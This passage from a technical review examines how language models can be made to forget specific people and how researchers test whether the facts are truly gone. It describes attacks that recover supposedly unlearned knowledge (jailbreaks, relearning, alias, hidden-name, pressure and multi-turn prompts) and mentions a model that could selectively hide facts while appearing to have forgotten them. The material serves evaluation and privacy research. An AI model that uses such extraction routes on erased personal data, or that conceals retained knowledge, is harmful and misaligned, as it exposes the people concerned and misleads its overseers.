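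One of their examples shows that recognising a person is separate from having a particular fact about them. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised his name, and they inhibited the refusal. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model refused. An engineer who changed only recognition could create the opposite mismatch, a model that still has the facts about a person but no longer recognises them.

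### Steering beyond the natural range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, re-examined the two features from Gemma 2 2B. They reproduced the steering result on 400 questions about unknown entities, raising the share that the model declined to answer from 33 to 79 percent. When they then set the unknown feature to a high value that still occurs on ordinary text, and only at the last token of the name, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it at the same token to the extreme value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

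They also paired 148 questions about known entities with similar questions about unknown ones. The model declined the questions about unknown entities 27.7 points more often. Copying the unknown feature's value from each unknown entity to its known partner reproduced only 12 percent of that gap, and the effect was not statistically significant. Changing this single feature therefore seems to be a poor way to make the model treat a known person as unknown.

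A broader direction worked much better in one model. Che and Li took the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities and copied each activation's component along that direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reproduced 89 percent of the gap, so the model declined to answer about known entities almost as often as about unknown ones. In Gemma, it reproduced 27 percent. The difference between known and unknown entities may be spread over many features, and an engineer would then need to change them all together.

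Another of their experiments tested whether the known feature helps the model recall facts. It used 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same entity, such as *Battlefield Play4Free* and BFP4F for a video game. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used the common name. Copying the whole vector from the common name to the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but copying only the known feature's value made no difference. The vector must therefore contain the facts, or what the model needs to find them, but the known feature does not.

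Making a model treat a known person as unknown does not guarantee that it will refuse to answer questions about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, steered Gemma 4 12B along a familiarity direction and raised its refusals about well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent. But it was the only one of the study's twelve models that refused such questions without steering. The activations of Qwen3 14B distinguish real people from invented ones, yet the model confidently made up answers about obscure Polish people and places. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) identifies a direction that perfectly separates real entities from fake ones, such as the country "Norlandia", but this direction makes words of refusal less likely. Models like these could make false statements about a real person they treat as unknown.

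### Tying the change to one person

The same recognition features respond to all known entities, so they are difficult to use for removing one person. Ferrando and colleagues also edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream to stop it writing along the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply for all four types of entity. A similar edit to the known direction would risk making the model treat everyone as unknown. To remove one person, an edit needs to change the features only when that person's name appears.

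In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) train the model's weights on the target's name so that the model treats that person as unknown. They first give every SAE feature in every layer a recognition score, which is the difference in firing rates between known and unknown people that Ferrando and colleagues used. A feature that is active for 70 percent of known people and 20 percent of unknown ones scores 0.5. Features that score above 0.4 form the known set, and those below −0.4 form the unknown set.

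The known names come from a source such as Wikipedia, and the unknown ones from a set such as TOFU's invented authors. This choice could affect which features the method selects. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that a related signal of familiarity could partly distinguish obscure real athletes from invented ones, scoring between 0.70 and 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Some of the signal may therefore reflect how plausible a name looks, and some features in the unknown set might respond more to made-up names than to unfamiliar people.

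For a target such as Stephen King, the loss at one layer is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{j\in\text{known}}\max(z_j+c,\,0)+\sum_{j\in\text{unknown}}\max(-z_j+c,\,0),$$

where $z_j$ is the encoder's value for feature $j$ before the SAE sets low values to zero, and $c$ is 1. Using this earlier value matters because an inactive feature would otherwise give training nothing to work with.

Suppose the layer has two known features, with values of 3 and −0.4 at King's name, and one unknown feature with a value of −2. The known features contribute 4 and 0.6 to the loss and the unknown feature contributes 3, for a total of 7.6. The loss reaches zero once both known features are at −1 or below and the unknown feature is at 1 or above. At that point the loss no longer changes the model, whereas gradient ascent keeps lowering an answer's probability without limit. However, Gemma's SAEs count a feature as active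 only above a learned threshold, so a value of 1 may not always be enough to activate an unknown feature.

The training input is just the name, and the loss uses only the activation at its last token, so the engineer doesn't need to collect passages about the person or list any facts. Training on all layers at once was unstable, so Yamashita and colleagues pick a random layer each time. The loss has no term to protect other people, so the change could spread to someone with a similar name or profession. Only the rule for when to stop training limits this damage.

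### Results on 100 famous people

Yamashita and colleagues tested the method on 100 people from RWKU. They also ran three versions each of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, training on passages about the person, on the person's full name, or on only the last token of the name. For each of these three methods, the table shows the version with the lowest overall score on the target. Scores are the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer, so they cannot be compared directly with RWKU scores from other studies.

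| Model and method | Target: fill-in-the-blank | Target: plain questions | Target: attacks | Target: all | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 80.7 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Gradient ascent (last token) | 71.2 | 66.7 | 58.6 | 65.5 | 83.8 |
| NPO (passages) | 67.7 | 67.2 | 72.9 | 69.3 | 83.7 |
| RMU (last token) | 56.9 | 49.4 | 64.5 | 56.9 | 83.8 |
| Recognition features | 46.2 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 46.8 | 83.5 |
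| Gemma 2 9B, original | 84.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Gradient ascent (last token) | 79.6 | 70.0 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 83.2 |
| NPO (passages) | 77.9 | 70.6 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 83.2 |
| RMU (full name) | 77.3 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 82.5 |
| Recognition features | 60.4 | 48.2 | 62.6 | 57.1 | 82.2 |

Changing the recognition features removes the most knowledge of the target in both models, and every method scores nearly the same on retained knowledge. The advantage of changing these features is smallest under attack, where gradient ascent on the last token comes within three points of it in both models.

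General abilities declined slightly. Accuracy on a broad knowledge exam fell from 65.9 to 65.1 percent in Llama and from 72.8 to 70.9 percent in Gemma. Scores on a set of trivia questions fell by about three points in both models.

The stopping rule explains why retained knowledge hardly changed. Yamashita and colleagues checked each model every 10 epochs (50 training steps), for up to 200 epochs, and kept the last version before retained knowledge fell by more than 10 percent. This is a sensible way to compare methods at similar levels of damage, but the checks were far apart. If gradient ascent badly damaged a model between two checks, they would keep the earlier version and miss any better stopping point in between. For three people, they also checked after every epoch. Their method kept retained knowledge high as the target score fell, while the other methods tended to lower both together.

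The three versions of RMU help separate the effects of location and recognition features. In Llama, training RMU on the last token of the name instead of on passages lowered its target score from 79.2 to 56.9. Using recognition features instead of a random direction lowered the score by another 10 points, so more of the improvement came from the location. In Gemma, all three versions of RMU scored between 73.9 and 75.1, so location made almost no difference, while using recognition features lowered the score to 57.1. Training the model on an equal number of randomly chosen SAE features would show more directly whether recognition matters.

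### Changes inside the model

Yamashita and colleagues also looked for traces of 20 people in the edited models. They measured the attributes rate, the share of the top 50 words in the vocabulary projection that are associated with the person. Gradient ascent barely changed this rate in Llama, even after long training to suppress the answers. Changing the recognition features lowered it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers.

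This is evidence of an internal change that gradient ascent doesn't produce. The recognition features also changed as intended, with the known ones less active and the unknown ones more active, but that is less informative because the loss trains those features directly and doesn't include the attributes rate.

However, Yamashita and colleagues trained the models for these internal measurements longer than the ones in the table, until the target score reached zero or 200 epochs had passed. This extra training may have removed more of the models' other knowledge. Nobody has shown that the attributes rate is also similarly low for the version with a target score of 46.8.

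A low attributes rate also doesn't prove that the facts are gone, because the measure depends on which words rank highest. Suppose "novelist" and "horror" are among the top 50 words for Stephen King. If training adds a large component that promotes 50 unrelated words, those two words could drop out of the list even though the part of the vector that encodes them stays the same.

### Removing facts or blocking access

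The loss depends only on the recognition features, so a model could achieve a low loss by changing those features at the name, without losing any facts. The extraction heads might then attend less to the person representation, and the model might refuse to answer. The steering experiments show that both effects are possible without removing the facts.

But the training can also change the early layers that look up the facts. Recognition features are clearest in the middle layers, and they may be active partly because an earlier lookup succeeded. If so, training could make King's name resemble an unknown name by stopping the early MLP layers from adding facts to it. This possibility is consistent with the fall in the attributes rate and with the Google DeepMind team's finding that known names produce larger MLP outputs than unknown ones. The experiments do not show which of the two changes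 the model learned.

The results suggest that the model learned more than a habit of refusing questions. Ordinary refusal training on RWKU greatly lowered scores on plain questions but left most fill-in-the-blank answers intact. Changing the recognition features lowered both scores in Llama, from 80.3 to 37.9 and from 80.7 to 46.2. The training that changed these features also never showed the model a question or a refusal.

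Still, the edited Llama answers nearly half of the questions about the target correctly, and the edited Gemma answers more than half. Stopping early could account for many of these answers, since the recognition features may not have reached their intended values. Others could come from the second routes that Hochman and colleagues found for most facts, or from clues in the question. Averages over 100 people also don't show whether the method removed a similar share of knowledge about each person or worked well for some and hardly at all for others.

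The attack scores are another reason to suspect that some facts are still in the model but harder to reach. The original Llama scores almost the same on attacks and plain questions, at 82.4 and 80.3. After the edit it scores 56.3 and 37.9, so attacks obtain answers that plain questions often do not. A possible explanation comes from Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), who found in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* that refusals for lack of knowledge and for safety share a direction in the model's activations, and that later layers then distinguish the reason. Where forgetting depends on a refusal, a jailbreak designed to defeat safety refusals might also recover what the model appeared not to know.

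## Testing whether the person is gone from inside the model

If an unlearned model no longer answers questions about Stephen King, the facts may be gone, or the model may still contain them without producing them. Researchers have four main ways to tell the difference. They can read the model's hidden states (residual-stream vectors), inspect the weights that held the knowledge, retrain the model on some of the forgotten facts, or copy internal activity from one model into another.

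### Reading the hidden states

Vocabulary projection takes the least compute of the tests because it needs no training. Patil, Hase and Bansal used it in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023) to recover facts from GPT-J after deleting them one at a time with ROME or MEMIT. One of their attacks collects the top tokens from several layers, up to 20 in all, and succeeds if the deleted answer is among them. Another collects the tokens whose probability changes most from one layer to the next, because a suppressed answer often becomes more probable in the middle layers and then disappears before the output.

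Allowing an attacker 20 guesses is reasonable for personal data. Someone who asked a company to delete their work address would not be satisfied if an attacker could reliably get a list of 20 addresses that included it.

After ROME edited the model to give a meaningless response, these attacks recovered up to 38 percent of the answers on CounterFact, and 18 percent with a single guess. After MEMIT, they recovered 89 percent on a different set of questions. Some of these successes may be luck, since a list of 20 plausible countries will often include the right one.

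Patil and colleagues then changed the edit to also make the middle layers' projections as uninformative as possible. With ROME, this reduced the success of both attacks on CounterFact to about 2 percent. But when they sampled 20 answers to reworded questions, the correct one still appeared 28 percent of the time. The projections no longer showed facts that the model could still produce. Similarly, the attributes rate fell after training on recognition features, but the model may still be able to produce the facts.

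A trained probe can find information that does not line up with the model's vocabulary. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder for each layer to write out answers from that layer's vectors, using 80 percent of the questions the model was meant to forget, and tested it on the rest. One question asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. A Llama 2 7B model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. RMU models had done well against linear probes on multiple-choice questions, but the decoders recovered much more from these models.

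Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a vector can contain information that has no effect on the output. The last step of a model turns a vector $x$ into scores $Wx+b$, one for each token. Suppose that moving along some direction $v$ raises every score by the same amount. Then, for any number $c$,

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(x+cv)+b\big)=\mathrm{softmax}(Wx+b),$$

because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 8 and 6. A model could therefore encode a birthplace along $v$ without becoming any more likely to state it.

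This explains how facts can survive unlearning, and why a decoder may find information that the model never uses. A decoder can also learn from its own training questions. If an author appears in both the training and test questions, some of the apparent leakage could be guesses based on what the decoder learned in training.

The same team developed PARS, which trains a model to defeat these decoders while the decoders are trained to read the model. On TOFU, PARS left less of the forgotten material in the model's answers than NPO (13.0 versus 18.6), but after relearning, both models scored 20.4. Making facts harder to decode did not make them harder to relearn here, although PARS resisted relearning better than the other methods on a set of news articles.

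### Inspecting the weights

Hidden states depend on the prompt, so a test that reads them can miss a fact if the prompt doesn't elicit it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, avoided this problem by examining the output vectors of individual MLP neurons. They projected these vectors onto the vocabulary, used GPT-4 to find vectors that clearly expressed a single concept, and checked the best by hand. They then added noise to each vector and kept it only if the noise changed the model's answers about that concept much more than its answers about other concepts. This left 285 vectors in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. The top tokens for the Harry Potter vector include "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

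The table shows how much several methods changed these vectors in Llama 2. Token overlap is the number of top tokens that appear in both the list from before unlearning and the list from after, divided by the number that appear in either. The last two columns compare the model's answers with its original ones, and a score of 1 means identical wording.

| Method | Token overlap | Cosine similarity | Answers about the target | Answers about other concepts |
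|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT, trained to give an empty response | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| Noise added to the concept's vector | 0.058 | 0.194 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

In a list of 200 tokens, an overlap of 0.988 means that about one token has changed. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU changed the model's answers a great deal while leaving the vectors almost intact. MEMIT changed the vectors more and did less damage to other concepts. The overlap in the last row is low because the edit itself destroyed the vector. The model still gave much of its original answer after that edit, so other weights must also hold knowledge of the concept.

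Hong and colleagues also found that jailbreaks make these vectors more active in unlearned models, which they take as a sign that jailbreaks bring back suppressed knowledge. One automated attack raised the average activity from 2.14 to 3.51 in a model unlearned with gradient difference. But it also raised the activity from 2.50 to 4.02 in the original model, so the increase is not specific to unlearning.

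An unchanged vector does not prove that the model can still use it. The vectors in Llama come from layers 12 to 27, well after most enrichment, so an edit to the early layers could stop a person's name from activating one of them without altering the vector. The test also works only for concepts that have a clear vector of their own, which a private person is unlikely to have.

### Retraining on some of the facts

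Relearning tests avoid the need to know where the facts are. If $Y$ is the answer to a question, $\theta$ the original weights and $U$ the unlearning method, Deeb and Roger's definition of removal is

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

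Their retraining test approximates this. They unlearned the facts from Llama 3 8B as plain text, but used multiple-choice questions for retraining (628 facts) and testing (157). The recovery rate is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}.$$

The original model gets the same retraining, so improvement from practice with the question format does not count as recovery. By this measure, recovery was at least 88 percent for pretrained facts. Accuracy on the forgotten facts recovered even when the researchers applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on other knowledge fell to 25 percent.

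For invented people's birthdays, recovery was still high after RMU but below 35 percent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger also retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it reached at most 31.2 percent accuracy. If the original model scored close to 100 percent, a recovery rate of 35 percent would be little better than that model's result. The two output-level methods may therefore have removed most of the facts in this experiment, while the representation-level method mostly hid them.

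A model might also learn to hide facts about chosen people while still answering questions about everyone else. To see if retraining could detect this, Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. Accuracy was 35 percent on the unlearned birthdays and 82 percent on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83 percent, so the test can detect selective hiding. They warn that it could fail if the model hid each fact in a different place.

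Relearning tests can also teach the model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. Learning some people's birthdays doesn't help a model guess other people's, but most facts about a single person are related. A model retrained on Stephen King's books and home state could guess much more about him. Feng, Xu and colleagues show that some tests add substantial new information to the model, and they recommend adding as little as possible (*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, 2025).

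The speed of relearning is also hard to interpret without a comparison. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) provides one by retraining models on the forgotten TOFU authors. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or refusal training regained the facts quickly. Models unlearned with the paper's own method regained them more slowly, but still faster than a model that had never been trained on those authors.

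A model may relearn slowly because unlearning damaged it overall, not because the knowledge is gone. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) retrained 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. Retraining raised accuracy by 27 points after unlearning with RMU, but hardly at all in models whose general behaviour had collapsed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) made a fairer comparison by applying Deeb and Roger's test to models that had forgotten equally well and had similar errors on ordinary text. Its method still reduced recovery, so the improvement did not come from a lower starting point or extra damage.

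*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports a more encouraging result for newer models, including Qwen3.5 9B. Further training on the retain set did not bring back what the paper's own method had removed. This attack is weaker than Deeb and Roger's because the retain set contains none of the forgotten facts.

### Copying activity between models

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tried to restore forgotten knowledge directly, but in image classifiers, not language models. They trained a vision model to sort pictures into ten classes and then used 12 methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. With an SAE, they found features specific to birds and changed each one in the unlearned model to

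$$h_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\,(h_{\text{original}}-h_{\text{unlearned}}).$$

With $\alpha=1$, a feature in the unlearned model takes its value from the original model. The experiment used $\alpha=10$, which adds ten times the difference between the two values to the unlearned one, so a feature with a value of 1 in the unlearned model and 5 in the original would become 41.

In Jang and colleagues' test, accuracy on birds rose from 0 to 100 percent for several methods, and they conclude that most of the methods suppress knowledge without deleting it. However, accuracy also rose from 0 to more than 95 percent in a model they had retrained without any of the bird pictures. They suggest that this model kept bird features from its earlier pretraining, but the test itself may also have caused this rise, because it adds greatly amplified bird features from a model that still recognises birds.

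A failure to restore knowledge is also ambiguous. One method that resets layers left accuracy at 0 percent, which the researchers count as deletion, but the reset layers may have been unable to read the restored features.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) avoids the first problem by copying vectors in the opposite direction, from an unlearned language model into the original. If the original can still produce the forgotten answer from these vectors, they must contain useful information about it.

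At each layer $l$, they measure how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ be the fall with vectors from the unlearned model, and $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ the fall with vectors from a model trained without the forgotten authors. The score is

$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}\cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_l^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},$$

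where clip limits each ratio to between 0 and 1, and the sum leaves out layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ is negligible. Suppose the falls are 0.5 and 0.4 with the unlearned model's vectors at two layers, and 1 and 2 with the other model's. The score is then $(0.5+0.4)/3=0.3$, closer to intact knowledge (0) than to full removal (1).

In tests on TOFU with a small Llama 3.2 model, the patching score was the best of 20 measures at distinguishing models trained on the authors to be forgotten from models that were not, with an optimal threshold of 0.77. It also revealed a misleading result from vocabulary projection. For one question with the answer "historical fiction", a projection-based score of 0.801 suggested that refusal training had erased most of the information, but the patching score was only 0.209. Training had changed the vectors so that projection could no longer recover the answer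 from them, but the original model's later layers still could.

In another refusal-trained model, the average score was 0.624 for yes-or-no questions but only 0.025 for questions whose answer was a person's name. Targeting activations did not guarantee deeper removal either. RMU, which targets activations, scored 0.667 at its best overall settings, while the output-level methods NPO and SimNPO scored 0.619 and 0.739.

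Lee and colleagues replace vectors only where the model predicts the answer, not at the person's name. A method that stopped extraction heads from reading the name could therefore score well while leaving the facts in the person representation. Copying the vectors at the name as well would test for this.

### A model that never saw the person

A model that was never trained on text about a person will still score above zero on most of these tests. It can predict someone's likely nationality from their name, and a decoder or a round of retraining can improve its predictions. Its scores are therefore the baseline for complete forgetting, and higher scores from the unlearned model are evidence that it retains information about the person.

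This comparison can also reveal when unlearning has gone too far. In one test, Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to detect whether a text was in the training data, and they treated lower scores as better. The original TOFU model scored −1.8, the other unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. A score this extreme might itself reveal that someone had removed something. The patching score would not detect this problem, because it cannot exceed 1.

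TOFU provides a comparison model that was never trained on the person being removed. Making one for a real person would mean repeating pretraining, which *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls computationally infeasible for modern language models. Lee and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs no comparison model and uses only the average fall in log-probability. It ranked 150 unlearned models in almost the same order as the full score. It could suggest which of two methods leaves less information about Stephen King, but not whether either leaves as little as a model never trained on text about him would contain.

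The best comparison, a model trained without the person, is therefore available only for invented people. Models usually learn about invented people through fine-tuning, which can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Boglioni and colleagues offer a compromise by mixing invented people into continued pretraining. A second model trained on the same text without those people would provide a fair comparison, and the facts would be closer to those a model learns about real people.

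## Asking about the person without using the name

Most of the edits described so far take effect at the last token of a person's name, but people can ask about Barack Obama without writing "Obama". They might use a nickname, describe him as "the 44th US president", or ask a question whose answer is his name, such as "Who wrote *Dreams from My Father*?" An edit changes the answer only if the model uses the edited part to produce that answer.

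### Aliases and misspellings

An alias is still a name, so early layers can gather facts about the rapper Eminem at the last token of "Slim Shady" much as they do for "Eminem". But an edit made using "Eminem" may not affect the alias. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) notes that editing methods typically target particular MLP layers and subject tokens. The result therefore depends on the neuron activations that one form of the name produces.

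ROME treats those activations as a key, and its formula gives the share of an edit that an alias would receive. The earlier example of Pierre Curie and the other physicist can be adapted to aliases by making the first entry of each key large for every rapper and the second specific to Eminem. If the key for "Eminem" is (3, 1) and the key for "Slim Shady" is (3, 0.5), the alias receives 54 percent of the change. If the alias's second entry is 0, it receives 8 percent, the same as any other rapper. So an edit reaches an alias if the model has connected the alias with the person by the edited layer.

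Entity cells provide the best evidence that different forms of a name can converge in an early layer. Yona and colleagues repeated their search for the most consistent neuron, this time using altered names. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most spellings and phrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and the bureau's full name also shared a neuron in that layer. Reversing such a neuron should affect every form of the name that activates it.

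However, these case studies cover only one person and one organisation. Misspellings usually keep part of the name, and some cells seem to follow a shared last word (Japan and the Empire of Japan have the same top cell). "FBI" is stronger evidence because it shares no words with the full name, but many documents print the two forms together. Yona and colleagues also recorded only which neuron ranked first. Each layer of this model has 18,944 neurons, so the rest of the key could still differ. They did not test whether reversing Obama's neuron stops the model from answering questions that use an alias.

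Other models connect different forms of a name less reliably. Across spelling variants, acronyms and other languages, the top neuron stayed the same in 50 percent of trials with Llama 3.1 8B, 40 percent with Mistral 7B, and 30 percent with OLMo 7B and OpenLLaMA 7B.

A model may also recall less when a question uses a rare name, as Che and Li found with Gemma 2 2B. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a version of Wikipedia in which they had labelled every entity mention they could identify, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team". The models learned facts better when the text named the entity explicitly. If an unlearned model fails a question that uses an alias, researchers should check whether the original model could answer it.

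### Descriptions

When a prompt describes a person instead of naming them, the model has to identify the person before it can retrieve other facts about them. In the first layers, the vector at the end of "the 44th US president" probably represents the office more than Obama himself, so an edit keyed to "Obama" doesn't affect it. By the time the vector represents Obama, it may already have passed the edited layers.

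When a question doesn't name the person, the outcome could depend on whether the model writes the name before answering. For example, if asked who the 44th president married, the model might first write "Barack Obama". It then reads those words back as input, and the edit applies at the last token of the name as usual. If it answers immediately, his wife's name has to come from later layers, which the edit hasn't changed. Hochman and colleagues found that many facts have a second route through deeper layers, which suggests that those layers could supply the answer, but their prompts contained names.

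We have little direct evidence about the layer at which a model resolves a description to a person. Yona and colleagues report no test of full descriptions. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* gives an example in which "Diana, Princess of Wales" is resolved to Diana at layer 6, but that phrase includes her first name. A description without a name might be resolved at a later layer.

Middle layers can represent entities that the model never mentions in its answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) used the Jacobian lens to decode such entities from the middle layers while searching for chains of related facts. In Gemma 4 31B, adding the decoded entities to those in the model's answers raised the number of valid chains from 828 to 1,376. This is only indirect evidence about descriptions of people, because the experiment did not trace a description through the layers to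 the person it refers to.

### The reversal curse

Reverse queries give the model a fact and ask for the name. For "Who wrote *The Shining*?", the lookup starts at the title, and "Stephen King" appears only in the answer. An edit at the last token of King's name therefore has no effect until the model has already produced the name.

It might still work if the model stored "King wrote *The Shining*" as one fact that it could use in both directions. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that models often don't store facts this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact was paraphrased 30 times, always with the name first for some celebrities and the description first for others. When the question followed the order used in training, the largest model produced the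 right description 50.0 percent of the time and the right name 96.7 percent of the time. In the opposite order, accuracy was 0.0 and 0.1 percent. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the training text rarely mentions the parent first, though they could not check this. Models can answer in either direction when the fact is in the prompt.

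The way models learn offers an explanation. If $a$ is a name and $b$ a fact that follows it in the text, predicting the next token raises $p(b|a)$. By Bayes' rule, the reverse probability is

$$p(a|b)=\frac{p(b|a)\,p(a)}{\sum_{a'}p(b|a')\,p(a')}.$$

A model could in principle calculate this from what it has learned, but the calculation would have to include every person $a'$, and training on the forward order doesn't reward the model for doing it. The structure of MLP layers suggests the same asymmetry. A neuron that responds to "Stephen King" and adds "*The Shining*" to the residual stream doesn't also respond to the title and add the name.

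*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. After training on forward facts alone, one of its weight matrices has the form

$$W=\begin{pmatrix} * & 0\\ D & * \end{pmatrix},$$

where the positive diagonal of $D$ holds the forward facts and the asterisks stand for other entries. The reverse facts would have to be in the top-right block, which stays at zero, so the model scores the right name no higher than the wrong ones.

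Changing the training objective can remove the effect. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two GLM models on facts with the name first. Both models scored 0 percent on reverse questions when trained to predict the next token, but 88 and 74 percent when trained to fill in blanks using the words on either side. According to Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, the problem persists even after ordinary training on trillions of tokens, because many facts appear only rarely.

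Even a model that can answer questions in both directions may store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained Gemma 3 4B to reconstruct hidden words, which raised its accuracy on reverse questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45 percent. They then compared the MLP activations as the model produced its answer. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. Some distance is expected because the answers differ, but different facts about the same subject also have different answers, and their activations were closer together.

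Training text about a famous person states facts both after the name and before it, so an engineer may have to remove the associations from name to facts and, separately, those from facts to name. If the person is obscure, the model may never have learned to get from the facts to the name, so its failure to name the person from a description is not evidence that unlearning worked.

### Removing a fact in one direction

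Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, tested directly whether forgetting a fact in one direction removes it in the other. They took facts about places, films and people from Wikidata, trained each method only on direct questions, and then asked the reverse questions. The score is

$$1-\text{average overlap between the model's answer and the correct one},$$

so a higher score means more forgetting.

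| Method | Llama 3 8B: direct | Llama 3 8B: reverse | Mistral 7B: direct | Mistral 7B: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.096 | 0.253 | 0.364 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.985 | 0.322 |
| NPO | 0.635 | 0.209 | 0.992 | 0.730 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.487 | 0.289 | 0.831 | 0.425 |
| NEDS | 1.000 | 0.725 | 1.000 | 0.562 |

Gradient ascent made Mistral fail almost every direct question without reducing its ability to answer reverse ones. In Llama, NPO removed much of the direct knowledge but little of the reverse knowledge, while in Mistral it removed a good deal of both. Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, adds to NPO a loss that preserves related facts. It removed every direct answer from both models but left some reverse answers intact.

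AlphaEdit is the method in the table that edits the layers where the model looks up the subject. If the location of the edit were the main problem, AlphaEdit should do worse than NPO on reverse questions in both models. It does worse in Mistral but slightly better in Llama. Training only on direct questions may matter more than the location of the edit. An obvious next step is to add reverse questions to the forget set.

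The scores are rough. Dahal and colleagues kept only questions that the models could answer, but Mistral still starts at 0.364 on the reverse ones, presumably because its wording differs from the reference answers. Most of the facts also don't test removing a whole person. The closest evidence on that comes from CAE, which edits the name's last token so that the model answers that it doesn't know the person. CAE was less reliable when a question left out the name.

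Reverse queries are one case where output-level unlearning has an advantage, because the unwanted output is always the person's name and training can lower that name's probability directly. To remove Stephen King, for example, an engineer who edits the lookup layers instead would need to find every book, film or relative that leads to him.

### ERUF's recovery tests

Mahmood and colleagues tested all three routes on Llama 3.1 8B after using ERUF to target the 11 musical acts described earlier. ERUF derives its training examples from an activation direction computed for each person. Some prompts used aliases, some described the act, and some gave quiz-style clues, such as a song or a collaborator. Others hid the name, pressed the model for a specific answer, built up to the question over a simulated conversation, or combined it with a question about someone else.

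Overall, the share of prompts that recovered the target fell from 63.89 percent before unlearning to 20.15 percent after ERUF. With four other methods (OPT-OUT, SimNPO, ReGLU and LUNAR), it was between 54.41 and 74.63 percent.

| Kind of prompt | Before unlearning | After ERUF | Range for the other four methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 88.9% | 22.5% | 69.7–93.9% |
| Description | 69.7% | 21.3% | 52.5–85.9% |
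| Quiz-style clue | 79.0% | 15.5% | 55.1–90.9% |
| Hidden name | 40.0% | 21.7% | 38.2–63.6% |
| Direct request for a profile | 77.1% | 12.9% | 54.5–84.8% |
| Pressure to answer | 69.7% | 34.1% | 59.4–72.7% |
| Simulated conversation | 41.8% | 23.5% | 51.5–81.8% |
| Another language | 84.5% | 32.8% | 71.0–93.8% |
| Combined with another question | 39.8% | 5.0% | 25.0–68.2% |

Pressure to answer and other languages remained the hardest cases. Simulated conversations show the smallest improvement relative to the starting point, at 44 percent.

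The results for aliases, descriptions and clues are encouraging, but they depend on a broad definition of recovery. A response counts if

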